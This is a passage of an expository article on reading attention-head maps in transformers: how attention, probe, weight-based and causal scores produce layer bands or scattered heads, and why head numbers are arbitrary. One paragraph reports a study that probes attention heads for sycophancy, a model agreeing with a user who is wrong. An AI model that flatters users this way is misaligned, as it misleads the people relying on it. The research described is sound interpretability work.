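# Whole-Layer and Head-Specific Functions in Transformers: How to Read Them from Attention-Head Maps

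## Layers, heads and the two patterns

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current large language models and many image models. It processes its input in a stack of layers, and inside each layer several attention heads work in parallel, moving information between positions in the input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks, often want to know which heads take part in a given function, such as repeating a name from earlier in a text. They commonly show the answer in a head map, a grid of layers by heads in which each cell holds one head's score for the function. On some maps, all the heads in a layer score high together, so the layer alone is enough to predict the score. On others, only particular combinations of layer and head score high. "Head-agnostic" and "head-specific" describe these two patterns,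 but they are not established technical terms, and studies mostly use their own words, such as bands, clusters or scattered heads.

### From tokens to a sum over heads

A language model first cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. It holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones.

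Each layer has an attention part, which contains the heads, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. A head map covers only the attention part. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, which are raw scores for each possible next token. It then converts the logits into probabilities.

The attention part can be written as a sum. Let $x_j^{l}$ be the vector at token $j$ when it enters layer $l$. For each token $i$, head $h$ gives every token $j$ that it may draw on a weight $A_{ij}^{l,h}$. The weights are positive and add up to one over $j$, and in a model that predicts the next token, $j$ never lies after $i$. The head's output at token $i$ is

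$$o_i^{l,h} = W_O^{l,h}\,W_V^{l,h} \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{l,h}\, x_j^{l}$$

and the output of the whole attention part, with $H$ heads, is

$$a_i^{l} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} o_i^{l,h}.$$

The model adds $a_i^{l}$ to the residual stream. The formulas here leave out layer normalization, a rescaling step. *Attention heads of large language models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on heads, also leaves it out and uses the same sum.

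The original description of the transformer instead concatenates the outputs of all the heads and multiplies the result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, which turns the product into the sum above. It follows that heads in the same layer do not receive each other's output, since they all work from the same $x^{l}$, and that later layers receive only the total. Four heads that each add one unit in a given direction of the residual stream therefore have the same effect downstream as one head that adds four units while the other three add nothing. The head map breaks that total down by head.

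Each head has two separable parts. The query-key part sets the weights $A_{ij}$, which determine where the head attends. The better token $i$'s query vector matches token $j$'s key vector, the more weight $j$ gets. The value-output part, the product $W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to and in what form it adds the copy to the stream. Two heads can therefore attend to the same token and write unrelated information.

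In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the predominant design in modern large language models. Each query head still has its own queries and its own block of the output matrix, and the layer's output is still the sum over all query heads (*TransMLA*, 2025), so a head map still has one cell for each query head.

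### Building a head map

Take an invented model with four layers of four heads each, and a simple function, attending to the current token. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) scores this function with the mean of the diagonal entries of a head's attention pattern, the table of weights $A_{ij}$ with a row for each attending token and a column for each token that can receive attention. Suppose that on a text of four tokens the diagonal of head 2 in layer 3 is 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. The mean, 0.8, goes into the cell for layer 3, head 2 (usually written L3H2, though many papers count from zero). The other fifteen heads get their scores in the same way. One text gives little evidence for a score, and the paper averages over 128 sequences.

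Other functions need other scores, so a bright cell means something different on each grid, even though the grids look alike. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) fill the 144 cells of GPT-2 small (12 layers, 12 heads) with the share of each head's attention that goes to a part of speech, such as nouns or determiners. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) compute the average distance between an image patch and the patches it attends to, for each head of a small image model with eight layers and eight heads. In *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), a cell records how much the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong answer drops after an ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average.

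A head-agnostic function is one whose head score depends on the layer and hardly on which head of that layer one picks. On the map it draws a layer band, a line of high cells across all heads of a layer:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.9** | 0.1 |
| Head 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.8** | 0.2 |
| Head 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | **0.8** | 0.1 |
| Head 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.9** | 0.1 |

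The average of layer 3 is 0.85, and every head in it lies within 0.05 of that.

With a head-specific function, particular layer-head combinations carry the function while other heads of the same layers score low:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.9** | 0.1 |
| Head 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head 3 | 0.1 | **0.9** | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.8** |

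Layer 3 now averages 0.3, a value that fits none of its heads.

These are the two ends of a scale, and a map can fall anywhere between them. In the mixed case a few heads within a few layers score high:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.9** | 0.1 |
| Head 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.8** |
| Head 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.8** | **0.9** |
| Head 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

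Here, layers 1 and 2 have no high heads, but only half the heads in layers 3 and 4 are high, so knowing a head's layer isn't always enough to tell whether it is high.

The labels "whole-layer" and "head-specific" describe a function as measured by a given score, not a layer or a head. The same head can be part of a band for one function and stand out alone for another.

### Which way the band runs

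The band in the first sketch is vertical only because layers run along the horizontal axis. Vig and Belinkov put layers on the vertical axis and heads on the horizontal. So do Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Cognitive Mirrors*, which maps eight reasoning functions. On these maps, a layer band is horizontal.

A reader who mixes up the axes will mistake a whole layer for one head number repeated across layers, or the reverse. Mistaking a repeated head number for a layer is worse, because cells that share a head number have no natural connection. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, since their outputs are summed and the order of a sum doesn't matter. The shape of the grid does not always show which axis is which. GPT-2 small, for example, has as many heads per layer as it has layers, so its map is square.

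### Stripes inside a single head

Vertical lines also appear in a different kind of picture, the attention pattern of one head, which plots tokens against tokens. In the heatmaps of *Opening the Black Box* (2023), the attending tokens (queries) run down the vertical axis and the tokens they may attend to (keys) run along the horizontal axis, so a lit column means that all tokens attend to the same token. *Head Forcing* (2026), which is about a video generation model, uses the same layout and describes some heads as having a vertical stripe at the position of the first frame. Such a stripe shows one head's attention to one position in the input. It cannot be a layer band because it doesn't compare heads.

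The difference in scale is large. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) collects attention patterns from StarCoder2, a family of models that write program code. One run of the smallest of the three models it studies gives 720 patterns, one per head, each covering 256 tokens of text. A head map of that model would have 720 cells, and each cell would reduce a 256-by-256 table of weights to one number. Vig and Belinkov also have a figure that combines both kinds of picture. It is a grid with layers as rows and heads as columns, and each cell contains a thumbnail of that head's attention pattern. Any line inside a thumbnail is about tokens.

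A stripe and a band can still occur together. If every head in layer 3 has a stripe at the first token, and each head's score is its attention to the first token, the head map will show a band at layer 3.

### What a layer band may mean

A layer band is easy to over-interpret because it can be taken as evidence that every head in the layer does the job alone, that the heads do it together, or only that the score doesn't distinguish between them.

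Suppose the function is repeating a name from earlier in the text, and the model gets the answer right whenever layer 3 adds at least four units to that name's logit. (This ignores the effect of later layers.) Each of the layer's four heads puts 0.9 of its attention on the name. If each head adds four units, any one of them is enough, and the model still answers correctly with the other three removed. If each adds one unit, the heads work jointly, and removing any one makes the answer wrong. Or head 2 may add four units while the other three copy information from the name that has no effect on this logit. A map of attention weights has the same band in all three cases. A map of logit contributions would distinguish the third case, but if its colour scale stretches up to the highest cell, it would have the same even band whether the heads add one unit each or four.

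*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) says that its top-scoring heads, which fetch information from earlier in a text, should be regarded as "collectively causal" and not as "individually load-bearing". We would also expect heads to work jointly under attention superposition, the hypothesis that several heads share one attention function while each head takes part in several functions.

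The way a score is computed can also hide differences between heads. Under grouped-query attention, a score that uses only the keys or only the values is the same for all query heads that share them. With a single group, which *GQA* (2023) equates with multi-query attention, every head in the layer gets the same score, so the map must show a band. The design of a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal vectors, can have a milder effect of this kind. Ma and colleagues train a probe to predict which reasoning function a question calls for, and before training they append to each head's vector the average over all heads in its layer. Heads in the same layer therefore share part of their input, which could make them look more alike than they are.

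Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may have a weight of zero simply because another head attends to the same token and fills the same role. A low value, shown as a dark cell, is therefore weak evidence that the head could not do the job.

The three claims lead to different explanations of the model. If each head suffices alone, layer 3 contains four copies of one mechanism, and a description of one covers the rest. If the heads work jointly, no single head has the function, and a paper that names one "the name-repeating head" is wrong about the model even if its measurements are right. If the score doesn't distinguish between heads, "layer 3 repeats names" is true only in the loose sense that the layer contains head 2, which repeats them.

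To remove the function in the first case, an editor must switch off all four heads. In the joint case, switching off one head is enough, but this also removes whatever else that head contributes. If head 2 performs the function alone, switching off the whole layer also works, but it removes the unrelated contributions of the other three heads.

Model designers face the same choice. The compute needed for full attention grows with the square of the text length, so some models replace part of it with linear attention, a variant whose compute grows only in proportion to the length. Most open-source mixed models switch whole layers. Tan and colleagues instead switch individual heads, keeping full attention only for those they identify as critical for retrieval. A designer who trusted a blind score's band would keep full attention in all four heads of layer 3 when only one needs it. Keeping just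 one head of a joint group would lose most of the function.

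## Choosing the score that fills the map

Each family of head scores measures a different part of what a head does. Attention-pattern scores use the attention weights $A$. Read-out scores test what information can be extracted from the head's output $o$. Weight-based scores use the matrices $W_O W_V$ and need no input text. Causal scores measure how changing the head's output affects the model's answer. The same function can appear as a layer band under one score and as a few isolated cells under another.

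### Attention-pattern scores

An attention-pattern score adds up the attention that a head gives to a chosen target. A common example is the induction score, which picks out heads that continue a repeated sequence. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, computed it for 12 language models. They drew 50 random tokens, $r_1$ to $r_{50}$, and gave the model the same sequence twice in a row. At the second copy of a token, written $r'_i$, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first copy, $r_{i+1}$. The score sums this attention:

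$$S_I^{l,h} = \sum_{i=1}^{50} A^{l,h}_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

Yin and Steinhardt divide the sum by the total attention, which puts it between 0 and 1. They then average the result over 1,000 sequences of random tokens, so ordinary word associations can't raise the score.

Whether such a score produces a band depends largely on how narrow its target is. The induction score counts attention to a single token out of the 50 or more that the head could attend to, so only heads that concentrate their attention on that token score high. With a broad target, many heads can score high. *ProxyAttn* (2025) took the 1,024 tokens to which one head attends most and added up the attention that other heads gave to them. The totals were very high in every layer except the first. A map of "attention to important tokens" would therefore show bands in almost every layer, even if the heads divide their attention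 among those tokens differently.

A score that has reached its maximum also looks uniform. In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) ran 500 maths problems through BERT, an older language model, and recorded which tokens got the most attention from each head. The mutual information between two heads measures how much one head's record reveals about the other's. Nearly every pair in the first layer scored 6.215, which Bouchaffra interprets as high redundancy. But 6.215 is the natural logarithm of 500, the highest value that 500 samples can give. Two heads reach it whenever each produces a different record for every problem, even if they attend to different tokens. The uniform values may therefore come from the sample size and not from the heads.

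When a score has a narrow target, heads that do something similar but not identical score low. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured the induction scores of heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 on ordinary text. They found a head that attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It matches the rhyme instead of the token, then copies the line break as a literal induction head would. Other heads match words across languages or opposites. The induction score measures only literal repetition, and these looser forms appear mainly in later layers, so dark cells there don't show that induction is absent.

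High attention also doesn't show that the model uses what the head copies. Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores but kept those with the highest causal scores. In models with more than a billion parameters, accuracy on tasks taught by examples in the prompt fell about as much as when they removed random heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that attention patterns are useful for forming hypotheses, but that researchers need interventions to establish which patterns drive the model's behaviour.

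### Read-out scores

A read-out score measures whether a head's output contains certain information. The usual tool is a linear probe on that output. With $N$ texts that played no part in the training, the score is the probe's accuracy:

$$S_{\text{probe}}^{l,h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat y\left(o_n^{l,h}\right) = y_n\right]$$

Here $y_n$ is the true label of text $n$, $\hat y$ is the probe's prediction, and the bracket equals 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. For a balanced yes-or-no label, random guessing gives a score of about 0.5.

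Probes tend to produce layer bands because all heads in a layer read the same residual stream. Suppose the stream at some token contains the vector $y\,u$, where $u$ is a fixed direction and $y$ is 1 if the user has made a mistake and −1 if not. A head that attends to this token writes $y\,W_O W_V u$ plus other terms. A probe can recover the label from this output unless the head's matrices map $u$ to zero or the other terms obscure it. Training fits the probe's weights to the label, so even a faint trace may be enough for high accuracy. Many heads can therefore score well even if later layers use the output of only one of them, or of none.

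The bands can also repeat from layer to layer, since the residual stream retains what earlier layers wrote. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) cites this as a reason not to simply choose the layer where a probe is most accurate. The paper traces which components of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, influence a probe and which influence the model's answer. For reasoning, one of the four concepts it tests, removing the components that influence only the probe changed none of the model's top answers. Removing those that influence only the answer changed 92% of the top answers and barely changed the probe's score. The paper trains its probes layer by layer, not on single heads, but a high score for a probe on a head's output likewise doesn't show that the head influences the answer.

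Maps of probe accuracy don't always show a band, however. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) maps probe accuracy for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, and finds the signal in a few heads in the middle layers. In the two models it examines, Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2, probes on the residual stream also did best in the middle layers. The information was therefore probably available to all the heads there, but only some passed it on in a form that the probe could detect. One reason may be that heads attend to different tokens. Another is that each head compresses its input into a short vector, of 64 to 256 numbers in the models Yin and Steinhardt tested.

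The sycophancy map sorts the heads in each layer by accuracy, so a column shows a head's rank, not its number. The gradual change from one side to the other comes from the sorting.

A simple check on a probe band is to train the same probe on the residual stream entering the layer. If that probe does as well as the probes on the heads, the band may reflect only the heads' shared input.

### Weight-based scores

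A weight-based score depends only on the trained model and not on any particular text. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, developed a method of this kind called MAPS. It combines a head's value-output matrix, written $W_{VO}$, with two matrices that all heads share. The embedding matrix $E$ holds the starting vector of each token in the vocabulary, and the unembedding matrix $U$ converts a vector in the residual stream into logits:

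$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

$M$ has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ estimates how strongly the head promotes token $t$ when it attends to token $s$. For five of their six models, Elhelo and Geva pass the embeddings through the model's first feed-forward network before computing $M$.

They then test whether a head implements a given relation $R$, such as country to capital. They collect a set $D_R$ of word pairs that express the relation and count how often the second word is among the $k$ highest entries in the row of the first:

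$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[t \in \text{top-}k(M_s)\right]$$

For most relations $k$ is 10, or 25 in the Llama-3.1 models, which have larger vocabularies. A head counts as implementing the relation if it succeeds on at least 15% of the pairs. GPT-2's vocabulary allows 43 country-capital pairs, so a head needs seven successes.

Fifteen percent is a low threshold, and the first of three checks tested whether random matrices could reach it. Elhelo and Geva drew these matrices with the same mean and spread as each layer's trained weights. In five models, none reached the threshold for any of the 20 relations. In GPT-2 xl, five random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

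The second check compared the scores with what heads output when the model runs on prompts such as "This is a document about England". When the head could attend only to the word in question, the correlation in Llama-3.1 8B was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations, but lower for a few, such as matching an occupation to its workplace (0.44).

The third check was ablation. Removing the 75 highest-scoring heads from Pythia 12B lowered its accuracy on capitals from 0.97 to zero, while removing 75 random heads lowered it only to 0.95. Accuracy on control tasks hardly changed. The evidence is weaker for the largest model, Llama-3.1 70B, where removing 133 heads for the official languages of countries lowered accuracy only from 0.96 to 0.90.

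MAPS can also start from a head instead of a relation. The method finds the 30 tokens whose vectors the head amplifies most, lists the five words the head promotes most for each, and uses GPT-4o to describe any pattern. For example, one head in Pythia 6.9B maps units of time to longer ones, such as weeks to months. Elhelo and Geva applied this to 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B and got a description for 62% of them. The share per layer was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers and 20% to 60% in the early and last layers.

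The 62% is probably too high. Human annotators checked 272 heads and agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases on whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the remaining cases, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the annotators could not see. If the sample is representative, about 17% of all heads got a description without a visible pattern, and the share with a real pattern is closer to half.

Weight-based scores tend to produce scattered high-scoring cells, because each head usually has its own value-output matrix and the scores don't depend on the input the heads share. Grouped-query attention weakens this tendency, and grouped heads in Llama-3.1 often implement the same relations. The map is usually less sparse than a map of causal scores. In GPT-2 xl, 60 heads pass the threshold for the country-to-capital relation, and their scores vary widely.

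Differences between layers need more caution because MAPS can detect only functions that can be expressed as pairs of vocabulary tokens. It misses functions that depend on position, and early layers may implement others that token pairs can't express. A dark region on the left of the map may therefore reflect the limits of the method.

The score also leaves out the query-key part, so it doesn't show whether the head attends to the relevant token. Head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small has a name-copying score of 0.88. On the "This is a document about" prompt, the head promoted the name in only 23% of cases, but on a prompt of repeated names, it did so in 92%.

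### Causal scores

The most common causal score is the loss in performance after the ablation of one head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, computed it for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a copying task. The model reads four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should continue with the fourth. The score is the drop in the log-probability of the right word $y$, averaged over texts $x$:

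$$\Delta^{l,h} = \text{mean}_x\left[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p\left(y \mid x,\; o^{l,h}=0\right)\right]$$

The five highest-scoring heads averaged 0.412 on texts that Huang had not used to select them, a drop that cuts the probability of the right word by about a third. Three of the five are in the first layer, but random sets of other heads from the same layers averaged only 0.051, so knowing the layer would not have been enough to find these five.

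Single-head causal scores are usually sparse like this. Tan and colleagues, whose model design keeps full attention only in selected heads, measured how much each of the 448 query heads in Qwen3-1.7B affects the model's ability to find a fact in a long text. They summarized each layer with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all heads matter equally and approaches 1 if a single head accounts for the whole effect. The coefficient averaged 0.622 across layers, and a few heads accounted for most of the effect even in the most important layers.

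Some of this sparsity may come from the procedure, because when one head is removed, the others may be able to do its work. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed four heads in the first layer of a trained model, one at a time and then together. Accuracy on the test task fell from 0.843 to 0.831, 0.807, 0.772 or 0.596, depending on which head was removed, and to 0.151 when all four were removed. The single drops add up to 0.366, about half of the joint drop of 0.692, so a map of single-head removals would understate the heads' combined effect. On that map, one of the four cells would stand out and another would be almost dark. If several heads can each do the whole job, the map could be dark throughout.

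Errors in the procedure can also change the map completely. Huang found a program that set a head-sized slice to zero after the multiplication by the output matrix. By that point, every number in the slice mixes contributions from all heads. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

The performance measure also matters, because accuracy can miss a head's effect when the model gets nearly all or none of the examples right. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the examples in a separate arithmetic task. In the arithmetic task, accuracy was already zero and could not fall further. In the copying task, a head can lower the model's confidence without changing any answer. Log-probability can still change in both cases.

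A high causal score does not prove that the head is specific to the task either, since removing it may disturb the model in general. Huang's five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, but in a larger run the difference was no longer distinguishable from that of random heads ($p = 0.274$). Setting a head's output to zero also puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so Yin and Steinhardt replace the output with its average.

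Ablating heads one at a time takes at least one run of the model per head. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) uses a cheaper score, the expected size of the product of a head's output and the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the model's training error, with respect to that output:

$$I^{l,h} = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\left\langle o^{l,h}(x),\; \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o^{l,h}(x)}\right\rangle\right|$$

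One forward and one backward pass give the values for all heads. The product approximates how the loss would change from setting a head's output to zero, but only if the loss changes roughly linearly with that output. Removing a whole head can be too large a change for the approximation to hold.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) applied a causal score and a read-out score to the same heads in each of four models, Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B). The prompts covered seven relations between words: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each relation appeared in three formats, as open questions in English, as open questions in French or Spanish, and as multiple choice in English. There were 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in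 total. Each prompt gave a few solved examples and then a new word for which the model had to supply the answer.

The causal score is the average indirect effect. A prompt for antonyms might read "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?". In the corrupted version, "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?", the examples no longer show the relation. The model runs on the corrupted prompt $\tilde p$, but one head's output is replaced with its mean output on intact prompts, $\bar o^{l,h}$. The effect is the gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

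$$\text{CIE}^{l,h} = p\left(y \mid \tilde p,\; o^{l,h} := \bar o^{l,h}\right) - p\left(y \mid \tilde p\right)$$

The head's score is the average over all prompts and datasets. The outputs of the top $K$ heads sum to a function vector, and adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task.

The read-out score comes from representational similarity analysis. For each head, Opiełka and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They compared these values with a second table that has a 1 where two prompts share a relation and a 0 where they don't, whatever the format. The score is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two tables:

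$$\text{RSA}^{l,h} = \rho\left(\text{similarity of outputs},\; \text{same relation}\right)$$

A head scores high if its outputs for antonym prompts are similar whether the prompts are in English, in French or in multiple-choice format. The outputs of the top $K$ heads are summed to form a concept vector.

The two scores had similar layer profiles in all four models when averaged over the heads of each layer, but their top heads were almost entirely different. The table shows how many heads the two top-$K$ lists shared. The number in brackets is the overlap expected from two unrelated rankings, which is $K^2$ divided by the number of heads.

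| Model | Heads | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0 (0.02) | 1 (0.4) | 28 (9.8) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 (0.005) | 0 (0.1) | 6 (2.0) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 0 (0.03) | 4 (0.5) | 39 (12.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0 (0.005) | 1 (0.1) | 13 (2.0) |

Among the top 100 heads, the overlap is about three to seven times what chance would give, so the scores are related. Shared layers may explain part of this, because the overlap expected by chance triples if both rankings draw most of their top heads from the same third of the model.

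Patching within a single format might favour heads tied to that format, so Opiełka and colleagues inserted outputs from one format into prompts of another, in all six combinations for Llama 3.1 70B. The top five heads always included at least one of the original function-vector heads and never a concept-vector head.

The concept-vector heads can still influence the model. In one test, a prompt mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty", and the model gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. A concept vector from English open questions raised that probability by 49 percentage points, and one from multiple-choice prompts raised it by 35. The function vector from English open questions raised it by 56 points, but the one from multiple-choice prompts mainly promoted an opening bracket. Concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so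 they seem to strengthen a task that is already present.

Two scores can therefore give similar layer profiles but highlight different heads. A researcher who reports only that antonyms involve certain middle layers would reach much the same conclusion with either score, but a list of "antonym heads" would change almost completely. This is possible because different maps can have the same layer averages. In a layer of 64 heads, one head at 0.64 and 63 at zero have the same average as 64 heads at 0.01. Average indirect effects are very sparse, with most heads close to zero.

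Yin and Steinhardt found a related difference between the induction score and a causal score of the same type as the average indirect effect. In seven of their 12 models, the top 2% of heads on one score did not overlap with the top 2% on the other, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the top heads on one score were typically around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other, so a list of top heads can hide a correlation that the full map would show.

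### Scaling the scores

Researchers often rescale head scores before plotting them. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) describes two options, dividing each score by the total for its layer or by the total for the whole model:

$$\tilde S_{\text{layer}}^{l,h} = \frac{S^{l,h}}{\sum_{h'} S^{l,h'}} \qquad\qquad \tilde S_{\text{global}}^{l,h} = \frac{S^{l,h}}{\sum_{l'}\sum_{h'} S^{l',h'}}$$

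Global scaling keeps the proportions between all cells. Layer-wise scaling gives every layer the same average, which erases layer bands. In the invented four-layer map, the band at layer 3 has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, which layer-wise scaling turns into 0.26, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.26. Layer 1 goes from 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, so head 3 of a layer that is barely involved is now brighter than any head in the band. Layer-wise scaling works for comparing heads within a layer, but not for deciding whether a function is head-agnostic.

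### Which score for which question

| Question | Score | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the head attend? | Attention to a defined target, such as the induction score | A broad target draws bands; a narrow one misses similar behaviour |
| Does the head's output contain a piece of information? | Accuracy of a linear probe | Shared input can draw a band although the model uses only one head |
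| Does the head represent a concept in the same way across formats? | Representational similarity | A high score doesn't show that the head drives the answer |
| What would the head write if it attended to a given word? | MAPS relation score | The head may rarely attend to that word; early layers may look empty |
| Does the model need this head for the task? | Drop in log-probability after ablating the head | Other heads may cover for it; a large drop may be general damage |
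| Can this head's output restore the right answer? | Average indirect effect of patching | Heads that work only in combination may score near zero |
| Which heads deserve a closer look when ablating each one costs too much? | Output times gradient | The estimate can be poor when removing a head is a large change |
| Does a group of heads matter although no single head does? | Drop in log-probability after ablating the group | The result doesn't show how the heads divide the work |

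## Reading the two axes of the map

Layer numbers on a head map give the order in which the model computes, while head numbers are normally arbitrary.

### Why heads can trade places and layers can't

Take any reordering $\sigma$ of the $H$ heads in layer $l$. Give position $h$ all the weights that head $\sigma(h)$ had before, meaning its query, key, value and output matrices. Position $h$ now produces the output $o_i^{l,\sigma(h)}$, and the attention part as a whole produces

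$$a_i'^{\,l} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} o_i^{l,\sigma(h)} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} o_i^{l,h} = a_i^{l}.$$

Reordering the heads in a layer doesn't change its output, because the sum still contains the same $H$ terms. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, use this fact to line up two models before merging them. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, add that each layer can be reordered independently. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, therefore has $(12!)^{12}$ equivalent head numberings, more than $10^{104}$.

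However, a head's weights have to move together. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) checked this on a layer with two heads that each work with four internal numbers. Of the 40,320 ways to reorder the eight numbers, exactly 1,152 preserved the output. These were the orders that keep each head's four numbers together. There are 24 × 24 × 2 of them, because each head's numbers can be ordered in 24 ways and the two heads can be swapped. So a head is a real unit of the model, even though its index is arbitrary.

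The number of heads that perform a function is a little less fixed. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, point out that one head equals the sum of two heads that share its attention weights and have value-output matrices $\alpha W_O W_V$ and $(1-\alpha) W_O W_V$. A model with an unused head could therefore perform the same function with one head or two. If it used two, both cells would be as bright as the original on a map of attention weights, but they would split the original's value on a map of logit contributions.

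Renumbering can change the look of a map completely. In the earlier sketch of a head-specific function, the high cells were head 3 in layer 2, head 1 in layer 3 and head 4 in layer 4. If each of them becomes head 1 of its layer, the map looks like this:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.1 | **0.9** | **0.9** | **0.8** |
| Head 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
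| Head 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Renumbering the heads within each layer can turn scattered cells into a line without changing the model. A layer band stays visible under any renumbering because all the cells in its layer are high. Statements about a head map should therefore stay true when someone renumbers the heads inside each layer. "One head in each of layers 2 to 4 scores high" meets this requirement, while "The function sits in the first heads" can become false.

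Layers can't be reordered in this way, because each one reads what the previous ones wrote. Suppose that layer 1 adds 1 to the residual stream and layer 2 adds a copy of whatever it reads. Starting from 3, the stream goes to 4 and then to 8. With the layers swapped, it goes to 6 and then to 7. Bar-Shalom and colleagues write that layers "admit no exact interchange identity". A run of high cells in layers 12 to 16 therefore covers consecutive steps of the computation, whereas a run across heads 12 to 16 of one layer is normally just a result of how the heads are numbered.

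Head numbers don't correspond between models either. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, on an attention score that other researchers use to detect made-up answers. For the token they plotted, head 13 in layer 30 scored near the maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral. Across all 1,024 matched cells, the correlation was 0.04. If both models had strong layer bands at the same depths, the bands would line up under any head numbering and the correlation would be higher, so the layers that score high on this token probably differ too.

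### How often chance draws a line

A line of high cells at one head number can look like a discovery, so it helps to know how often chance produces one. Take a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, and suppose that one randomly placed head in each layer scores high. Any two layers then have a 1 in 32 chance of sharing a head number, and any three have a 1 in 1,024 chance. The expected numbers of matching pairs and triples are

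$$\binom{32}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{32} = \frac{496}{32} = 15.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \binom{32}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{32^2} = \frac{4{,}960}{1{,}024} \approx 4.8.$$

These counts overlap, because four high cells at one head number make six pairs and four triples. It may be easier to count head numbers. On average, 11 or 12 of the 32 head numbers have no high cell, and two or three have three or more. A map on which one head number, such as 17, has high cells in three different layers is therefore about what to expect from chance.

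The chance of a coincidence also depends on whether the head number was chosen before looking at the map. For a number chosen in advance, the chance of five or more high cells is 0.3%. But people usually look at the map first and then pick the line with the most high cells, and the chance that at least one of the 32 head numbers has five or more is about 9%. Coincidences are also more common when each layer has more high cells. With two per layer, the expected number of matching pairs rises from 15.5 to 62.

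An apparent cluster at one head number needs a test, such as shuffling the heads within each layer many times and counting how often the shuffled maps are just as clustered.

### When a head number does mean something

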